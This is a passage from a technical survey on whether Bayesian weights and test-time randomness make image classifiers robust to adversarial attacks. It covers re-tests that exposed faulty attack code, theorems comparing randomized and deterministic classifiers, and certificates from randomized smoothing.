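The earlier *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* (Ye and Zhu, 2018) puts a probability distribution on the attacked images as well as on the weights. It uses Gibbs sampling, alternately drawing images given the weights and weights given the images. This produces samples from a joint distribution only if one exists with both of these conditional distributions, and Arce and colleagues prove that none does.

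A simplified version shows the conflict. Let the attacker favor pictures with a high loss and the learner favor weights with a low one:

$$p(x'\mid w)\propto e^{L(x',w)}, \qquad p(w\mid x')\propto e^{-L(x',w)}\,p(w)$$

If both conditional distributions came from one joint distribution, their ratio would be a function of x′ times a function of w. The ratio contains the term exp(2L(x′, w)), which does not factor this way for any useful classifier. The sampler's output is therefore not a posterior, though it may still produce a robust network.

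Arce and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the model instead of the inference. In their version, each clean training picture x passes through a random attack, p(x′ | x, w), and the label comes from the attacked picture x′. The posterior over the weights is then

$$p(w\mid D)\;\propto\; p(w)\prod_i \mathbb{E}_{x'\mid x_i,\,w}\big[p(y_i\mid x',w)\big]$$

This is an ordinary posterior for a model that includes the attacker. The attack depends on the image and the weights but not on the label, so the probabilities add up to 1. The attack can be Gaussian noise, PGD with random settings, a mixture of several attacks or a separate trained network. With a fixed attack and a single set of weights, the method reduces to adversarial training. Arce and colleagues report that training against a distribution of attacks also protected networks against kinds of attack not used in training.

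Arce and colleagues also derive a test-time defense. It uses a normally trained network, treats the input image as possibly attacked, and averages the prediction over the clean images it could have come from. In its simplest form, it weights each training image by the probability that the attack would turn it into the observed image. This requires storing the whole training set, and there is no known formula for that probability for attacks such as PGD. They therefore prefer the training-time version.

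Another way to answer the objection is to drop the requirement that a useful distribution over weights be a posterior in the usual sense. Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, start from generalized Bayesian inference, which lets any loss take the place of the negative log-likelihood. With the worst-case loss this gives what they call the robust posterior:

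$$q_\delta(w)\;\propto\; p(w)\,\exp\Big(-\sum_i \max_{\|x'-x_i\|\le\delta}\big[-\log p(y_i\mid x',w)\big]\Big)$$

It does not have to approximate the original model's posterior, so the objection does not count against it. They say other definitions are possible and that they chose this one partly because it is tractable.

They work it out for linear models, where the worst case has an exact formula. If the model predicts wᵀx and the attacker can move x by a Euclidean distance of up to δ, the squared error becomes

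$$\big(|y-w^\top x| + \delta\|w\|\big)^2$$

With an error of 1, a weight vector of length 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the attack raises the squared error from 1 to 1.21. Larger weights make the attack more damaging, so the robust posterior favors smaller ones. In experiments on real and synthetic data, it withstood attacks better than the ordinary posterior. The paper also derives upper limits on its error on new data, but only for linear regression, a much simpler model than an image classifier.

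The robust posterior also differs from what Adv-BNN optimizes. The maximum here is inside the average over weights, so the attacker knows which weights were drawn, while Adv-BNN puts it outside:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\Big[\max_{x'} L(f(x';w),y)\Big] \;\ge\; \max_{x'}\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\big[L(f(x';w),y)\big]$$

Adv-BNN could train for the left-hand side with a small change, drawing the weights once per batch and keeping them fixed through all the attack steps. Every attack would then have exact gradients, without extra computation. The attacks in training would be stronger than those at test time, where the attacker doesn't know the drawn weights, and this would probably reduce clean accuracy somewhat.

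The dispute matters when people use Bayesian networks for their uncertainty estimates, which are not guaranteed to be valid if q is not a posterior of a stated model. It does not affect robust accuracy, which is measured directly, so a network that scores well under a good attack is robust whatever its weights approximate. *Attacking Bayes* criticizes the earlier defenses for reporting only accuracy.

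The same objection applies to the work of Wicker and colleagues (2021), who changed the variational objective to train for certified robustness. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input within a given radius alters the prediction. According to Doan and colleagues, the method's certificates hold for small radii. *Attacking Bayes* found errors in the method's attack code. A network's accuracy on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) was 40% under the faulty attack and about 6% under a correct one. The errors discredit the measured accuracy but not the certificates, which don't depend on an attack.

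### The argument that Bayesian weights are enough

All these methods use adversarial training. Carbone and colleagues (2020) argued that a Bayesian network might resist gradient attacks without it. They proved that the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels averages to zero over the posterior in an idealized setting, where the training set is infinitely large and the network has far more weights than it needs to fit the data. The result holds for pictures on the data manifold, the thin region of pixel space that real pictures occupy. Individual networks drawn from the posterior can still have large gradients, but these cancel in the average.

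*Attacking Bayes* accepts the theorem but disputes the experiments in which Carbone and colleagues, and a follow-up by Bortolussi and colleagues (2022), reported that Bayesian networks on MNIST barely lost accuracy under attack. One network used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow method that, given enough time, draws samples from the exact posterior. The other used variational inference with an independent Gaussian per weight, as in Adv-BNN. The attack radius was 0.3 on pixel values from 0 to 1.

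| Network on MNIST | Clean, re-test | FGSM, reported | FGSM, re-test | PGD, reported | PGD, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 95.89% | 96.0% | 11.62% | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational inference | 97.35% | 93.6% | 51.45% | 93.8% | 0.07% |

Three errors in the original attack code caused the gap. The code applied softmax twice, averaged the gradients of the loss instead of attacking the averaged prediction, and let very large class scores overflow, which set the gradient to exactly zero for many images. The gradients in the experiments did vanish, as the theorem predicts, but because of rounding in the computer's arithmetic.

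The reported figures already showed both networks keeping slightly more accuracy under PGD than under the one-step FGSM, which Athalye and colleagues list as a warning sign of obfuscated gradients.

Even in the ideal limit, the theorem would not establish robustness. A zero gradient at the clean image gives a gradient attacker no direction to move in, but other images within the radius can still fool the network. PGD also generally starts from a random point off the manifold, where the theorem does not apply.

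### Other Bayesian networks under a working attack

*Attacking Bayes* then trained its own Bayesian networks, without adversarial training, and attacked them with 40 steps of PGD on the averaged prediction. The results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on at test time and treats the resulting networks as draws from a posterior. Function-space variational inference fits a distribution over the functions a network computes instead of over its weights.

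| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 93.46% | 23.95% | 4.74% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 94.12% | 26.45% | 4.23% |
| Variational inference | 94.75% | 37.17% | 5.25% |
| Function-space variational inference | 93.48% | 43.85% | 5.18% |

Under FGSM the Bayesian networks lead by up to 20 points. Under PGD they lead by half a point, which is less than the 2.3-point spread in the score for variational inference, so there is no meaningful difference. Testing only with FGSM would have suggested that Bayesian weights help a lot. The 4 to 5% accuracy that remains under PGD is not robustness either, since stronger attacks at this radius reduce an ordinary ResNet-18 to zero accuracy. The comparison gave the same result on MNIST and FashionMNIST and at smaller radii, where scores varied a good deal with the random seed and the training settings.

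Using HMC to approximate the posterior more accurately didn't improve robustness. On FashionMNIST, the HMC network had 6.73% accuracy under PGD, compared with 8.02% for an ordinary network of the same design. HMC is too slow for large networks, so this one had only about 100,000 weights, and *Attacking Bayes* leaves open how a larger one would do. The prior might matter more. According to *Attacking Bayes*, Blaas and Roberts (2021) found that narrow priors made a small network more robust but unable to fit the data, while wide priors let it fit the data but made it less robust.

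The widest reported gap between ordinary and Bayesian networks comes from Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*. On German traffic signs at radius 0.10, an ordinary VGG-16 kept 2.4% accuracy under PGD and a Bayesian one kept 78.8%, both without adversarial training. But they generated all the adversarial images against the ordinary network, so the Bayesian networks faced a transfer test, although the paper lists it under white-box attacks. A second ordinary network, trained from another random start, would also have resisted some of these images, and the paper has no such control. On their other dataset, satellite images of aircraft, the gap was much smaller, at 1.8% against 28.4%.

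Bayesian weights could still help detect attacks. The spread of the network's predictions should be wide on unfamiliar input, so a user could reject pictures with uncertain predictions. Smith and Gal (2018) reported that this worked on photographs of cats and dogs. *Attacking Bayes* traced the result partly to a mistake in the control pictures, which had noise added instead of an attack. The code clipped their pixels to the range 0 to 1 when the values ran from 0 to 255, which erased nearly all their content. The network's predictions on these nearly blank pictures were very confident, so its predictions on the attacked ones looked uncertain by contrast.

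*Attacking Bayes* tested whether uncertainty can be used to detect attacked pictures. It mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures, rejected the most uncertain ones first and averaged the accuracy on the rest over all rejection rates. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, random rejection 50% and the worst possible detector 12.5%. The attack used 40 steps to fool the network and 40 more to lower its uncertainty. The variational ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 scored 19.9%, so it mostly rejected clean pictures and kept attacked ones. It did no better (19.8%) when the attack ignored uncertainty. HMC was the best of the methods here, with 60.2% on MNIST, but it scored only 41.3% on FashionMNIST, worse than random rejection.

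## Whether randomness at test time can add robustness in principle

The re-tests show that particular random networks were less robust than their designers reported, but a better-designed one might still gain real robustness from its randomness. Theory can settle part of this question, and the answer depends on whether the network predicts from one draw of its noise or averages over many.

### Averaging over many draws

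With enough draws, the averaged prediction is in effect a fixed function of the picture:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_k\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[f_k(x; w, z)\big]$$

The noise then hides nothing from an attacker who knows the distribution of z. If g is more robust than a noise-free network, the reason must be the shape of g. For example, averaging might remove small regions around an image where the network misclassifies the input for only a few draws of z.

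Lucas and colleagues found this pattern in randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of a picture. Under PGD attacks, fixing the noise made no difference to robustness once each prediction used about five copies. They attribute the robustness to combining predictions from around the picture, which a deterministic network can also do.

### One draw, and a proof that it never hurts on average

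A network that answers from a single draw does keep something hidden, because the attacker must choose the altered picture before the draw. Each value of z gives a deterministic classifier h, called a member here, and the random network is a mixture that picks one member per prediction. Let R(h) be the risk of h, the share of pictures for which some change within the radius fools it. The risk of the mixture is

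$$R(\text{mix}) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_h\big[\mathbf 1\{h(x+\delta)\ne y\}\big]\Big]$$

where the indicator **1** is 1 if the member is wrong and 0 otherwise. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, prove that it is at most the average risk of the members:

$$R(\text{mix}) \le \mathbb{E}_h\big[R(h)\big]$$

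The proof is short. Fix a picture and a change δ. No member does worse at δ than at the change that is worst for that member:

$$\mathbf 1\{h(x+\delta)\ne y\} \le \max_{\delta'}\mathbf 1\{h(x+\delta')\ne y\}$$

Averaging both sides over the members preserves the inequality. The right-hand side does not depend on δ, so the inequality also holds for the δ that makes the left-hand side largest. Averaging over pictures and swapping the order of the two averages on the right gives the result. The swap requires the error to be jointly measurable in the picture and the member, which is true for neural networks with continuous activation functions.

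At radius zero there is nothing to maximize, so the two sides are equal. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) points out that randomness therefore cannot lower the best achievable error on clean images.

A mixture can satisfy this inequality and still be worse than its best member, which the designer could use alone, because the average member may be much worse than the best. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues work out exactly how far the mixture's risk falls below its members' average risk. For each picture, they take the share of members that can be fooled, each by its own worst change, and subtract the largest share that any single change fools at once. They call this the matching penny gap, after the game of matching pennies. The mixture's risk equals the members' average risk minus the average gap over pictures, so the mixture beats its best member only if the average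 gap is larger than the difference between the average risk and the best member's risk.

### Two classifiers with different weak points

Suppose classifiers A and B both label a picture correctly. One change within the radius fools A and another fools B, but no change fools both. Each classifier alone scores 0% on this picture under attack. A mixture that picks A or B with equal probability scores 50%, because the attacker has to guess which classifier will be used. With ten classifiers and no change that fools more than one of them, the mixture would score 90%.

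Gnecco Heredia and colleagues extend this to infinitely many linear classifiers. Each classifier's decision boundary touches the ball of allowed changes at a single point, which is different for every classifier. Each classifier alone has 0% accuracy under attack, but the mixture has 100%.

A majority vote can do even better than a random choice. With three classifiers whose weak points don't overlap, the random choice scores 67%, but the vote is always right because no change fools more than one of them. The random choice does better when a change fools most of the classifiers but not all. If the worst change fools 60% of them, the random choice is still right 40% of the time and the vote is wrong.

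Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, solved the case of two members completely. Let P be the share of pictures on which both can be fooled, but never by the same change. A mixture beats both members if and only if P is larger than the difference between their risks. The best mixture then uses each half the time, and its risk is

$$R(\text{mix}) = \tfrac12\big(R(A) + R(B) - P\big)$$

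If the condition fails, the designer does best to use the more robust member alone.

Suppose A keeps 50% accuracy under attack and B keeps 46%, so their risks are 0.50 and 0.54. The mixture beats A alone only if P exceeds 4%, and at P = 10% it reaches 53% accuracy. The theorem also implies that no mixture of the two can exceed 73%, because its risk can't fall below half of the larger risk. Dbouk and Shanbhag add that a large P is very hard to get in practice, because images that fool one network often fool another.

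### Members that surround one set of weights

PNI and Adv-BNN draw their members from a Gaussian around one set of weights, so the members may be too similar to have separate weak points. Let m be the margin, the score of the true class minus the highest other score. For small noise of size σ,

$$m(x+\delta;\, w+\sigma z) \approx m(x+\delta;\, w) + \sigma\, z^{\top}\nabla_w m(x+\delta;\, w)$$

If the gradient in the last term hardly changes within the radius, a given draw adds about the same amount to the margin at every δ. The change that lowers the noise-free margin most is then the worst change for every member, so it fools every member that any change could fool. The matching penny gap is therefore zero, and the mixture is exactly as robust as its average member, and so no more robust than its best one. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give a geometric version of this, a family of classifiers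 with parallel decision boundaries.

WCA-Net, which adds its noise just before the last layer, fits this description exactly when there are two classes. The score is wᵀf(x) + b + wᵀz, and the noise term wᵀz does not depend on the image. With ten classes, the noise shifts each class's score by a different amount, so the easiest target may be "dog" in one draw and "deer" in another, which can leave a small gap.

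The noise in PNI and Adv-BNN enters at many layers and its effect depends on the image, so their gap can be positive. The gap is probably small if the noise is small, and learned noise tends to shrink. Lee and colleagues' transfer test on MNIST also suggests a small gap for Adv-BNN, since adversarial images made against one draw of its weights usually fooled another. Such images transferred much less often with the GradDiv penalty, so the penalty pushes the sampled networks towards different weak points.

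### Theorems in favor of randomized classifiers

*Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* gives a guarantee for noise added to the output of one layer. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and no change within the radius moves the output of the layers before the noise by more than a Euclidean distance Δ. The KL divergence between the network's output distributions on the clean and the altered picture is then at most

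$$\kappa = \frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Later layers can't increase it. (The paper proves this for the more general Rényi divergence and for other kinds of noise.) It follows that an attack costs the network at most this much accuracy:

$$1 - e^{-\kappa}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[e^{-H(x)}\big]$$

where H(x) is the entropy of the random prediction on the clean picture. The limit holds against every attack, including those that average over any number of draws.

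This limit is loose, though. Suppose noise with σ = 0.25 is added to a CIFAR-10 picture whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 moves the picture a Euclidean distance of 1.74, so κ is about 24 and the formula allows the network to lose all its accuracy. At a distance of 0.1, κ is 0.08 and the loss is at most 8 points if the predictions on clean pictures never vary. If the network instead predicts one class 90% of the time and another 10%, the formula allows a loss of 28 points even when the attacker changes nothing.

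The theorem also applies only to noise whose distribution doesn't depend on the image. This excludes PNI and Adv-BNN, because the effect of weight noise scales with the activations it multiplies, and PNI's activation noise scales with the spread of the activations. The theorem also doesn't compare a noisy network with a deterministic one.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, do make that comparison, and prove that some randomized classifier outperforms any given deterministic one. Their assumptions are:

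- There are two classes, and every input is possible under both labels.
- Each deterministic classifier takes the sign of a continuous function.
- The attacker knows the classifier and the data distribution, and uses no randomness.
- The attacker pays a fee c, between 0 and 1, for each picture changed. (In another version the fee grows with the distance.)

The construction starts from any classifier A, finds the attacker's best response to it, and lets B be the best classifier against that attack. The mixture uses A with probability q and B otherwise, where q is below 1 but above both c and 1 − c. The attacker's score, errors minus penalties, is then strictly lower against the mixture than against A.

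The theorem's result depends largely on the fee c that the attacker is charged for each changed picture. With c = 0.1 and a probability q = 0.95 of using A, fooling A earns the attacker 0.85 per picture instead of 0.90. A change that fools only B succeeds 5% of the time, so it would earn less than the fee and the attacker doesn't make it. Robust accuracy is normally measured without a fee, and the attacker would then exploit B's weak points too. The theorem therefore doesn't show that mixtures have higher robust accuracy.

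Pinot and colleagues built such a mixture for CIFAR-10 and reported 55% accuracy under PGD, against 42% for adversarial training. The result did not hold up. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that PGD can miss adversarial perturbations even when the ensemble's members are linear. With an attack designed for mixtures, they found randomized ensembles more vulnerable than ordinary adversarially trained networks. They later proved that a true mixture can be a unique optimum only if it uses its networks equally often. This rules out the unique optimum claimed for Pinot and colleagues' defense, which used one network 90% of the time.

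Pinot and colleagues averaged exactly over their two networks, so too few draws did not cause this failure. PGD can fail when the networks' gradients point in opposite directions and cancel. The input then does not move and the mixture appears to score 100%, although an attacker who targeted only one network would reduce that to 50%.

### A deterministic classifier that does at least as well

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also prove a result that points the other way. Assume there are two classes, 0 and 1, and let p(x) be the probability that the random network answers 1. For any threshold t, define a deterministic classifier h_t that answers 1 when p(x) > t. Then

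$$R(\text{mix}) \;\ge\; \int_0^1 R(h_t)\,dt \;\ge\; \inf_t R(h_t)$$

so some threshold gives a classifier that is at least as robust as the random network, or comes as close to that as one likes.

To see why, take a picture of class 0 for which the attacker can raise p to 0.3 at most. The random network is wrong on it 30% of the time. Thresholds below 0.3 give classifiers that the attacker can fool on this picture, and higher thresholds don't, so 30% of the thresholds fail. The random network's risk is thus the average risk over all thresholds, and the best threshold can't be worse than the average. (The first inequality is an equality if p is continuous or takes finitely many values.)

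One of their examples has one picture of class 1 with probability 1/2 and three pictures of class 0 with probability 1/6 each. The lowest risk of any linear classifier is 1/3. Two of them, A and B, reach it, and an even mixture of A and B has a risk of 1/4. Thresholding the mixture gives only two distinct classifiers. One answers 1 if either A or B does and has a risk of 1/2. The other answers 1 only if both do and has a risk of 0. The average of these two risks is 1/4, the same as the mixture's risk.

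The classifier with zero risk is not linear, because its region for class 1 is a wedge. Randomness therefore helps when only linear classifiers are allowed, but not once they can be combined. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove in general that choosing at random among finitely many classifiers from a family doesn't help if the family is closed under unions and intersections of its class-1 regions. Neural networks of a fixed size probably don't satisfy this condition exactly, so randomness could still help them.

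The theorem covers noise injection. For input noise, the threshold classifier is randomized smoothing with a cut-off that can differ from one half. For a two-class version of PNI or Adv-BNN, the threshold classifier takes a vote over many draws of the weights. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives another general way to make classifiers that add noise to the input deterministic while keeping their performance.

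These deterministic replacements may need many passes through the network per picture, while a random network needs one. Dbouk and Shanbhag defend randomness for this reason. They report that their training method for random ensembles matches the robustness of adversarial training and of a deterministic ensemble with a fraction of the computation.

### More than two classes

The threshold theorem fails with three or more classes. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues explain a counterexample from earlier work that uses three equally likely pictures, each from a different class. The attacker can turn any two of them into the same altered picture, but not all three. A deterministic classifier must give each shared picture one label, so it can protect at most one picture from each pair. It therefore protects at most one of the three, and its accuracy under attack is at most 1/3. A random classifier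 that gives each of the two possible labels half the time reaches 1/2.

Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, study whether randomness at test time can add robustness when the data distribution is discrete. They identify three structural conditions the data must meet for randomness to help, and construct several distributions where it significantly lowers the best achievable risk.

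The effect probably doesn't matter much for CIFAR-10. In the three-picture example, pictures of different classes must lie within twice the radius of each other. At 8/255, this means they differ by at most 16 levels at every pixel, which should be rare for pictures of a cat and a truck, for example. Today's networks mostly fail on pictures that have a robust answer they haven't learned.

### Repeated attempts

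All these results measure the chance of an error on one submission. An attacker who can resubmit the same picture is more likely to succeed, an effect Lucas and colleagues describe as the "nag factor". A 30% chance of success per try becomes 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, over ten tries. The mixture of A and B that scored 50% is right ten times in a row only 0.1% of the time. The attacker needs to see only the predicted label.

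How much an attacker gains from repeated tries depends on how the network's errors are spread across pictures. If a network has 70% robust accuracy because it is right in 70% of draws on every picture, ten tries reduce that accuracy to about 3%. If it is always right on 70% of pictures and always wrong on the rest, its accuracy stays at 70%. Averaging over more draws moves a network towards the second case.

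Fixing the noise stops the repeated attempts, but a white-box attacker then knows which member to attack. For A and B, this lowers accuracy on the attacker's first try from 50% to 0%.

### Randomized smoothing and its certificate

Randomized smoothing also provides a certificate. With f for the base classifier and σ for the standard deviation of the noise, its prediction is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; \mathbb{P}\big[f(x+\eta) = c\big], \qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

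Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities of the two most frequent classes. Then g gives the same answer for every change whose Euclidean length is at most

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

as *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) states it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, a simpler and slightly smaller radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A), as *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) points out.

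The proof rests on the fact that moving the picture by δ is the same as moving the center of the noise by δ. The worst possible base classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and for that one the winning class's probability falls to

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\Big)$$

This stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The certificate depends only on how often f gives each answer under noise, so it holds for networks of any size. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) concludes that the designer only has to make the base classifier accurate on noisy images.

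With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.9, the simpler formula gives a radius of 0.32, which covers changes of about 1.5 levels to every pixel of a CIFAR-10 picture. Covering all changes of 8 levels takes a radius of 1.74. With the same σ, that would require fewer than one noisy copy in 500 billion to get a different label. More noise extends the radius but makes the pictures harder to classify. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work that extends the certificate to regions of other shapes or enlarges it by adding adversarial training.

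The certificate also requires many votes, because nobody can compute p_A exactly. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, a tester can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.375 at σ = 0.25. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, the radius at the same σ and confidence is only 0.95.

This certificate doesn't apply to PNI or Adv-BNN, because its proof requires that shifting the image be equivalent to shifting the center of the noise, which isn't true when the noise is in the weights. It could apply to RSE, whose first noise layer acts on the image itself, since the later noise layers can count as part of the base classifier. With RSE's σ of 0.2 and a p_A of 0.9, the certified radius would be 0.26.
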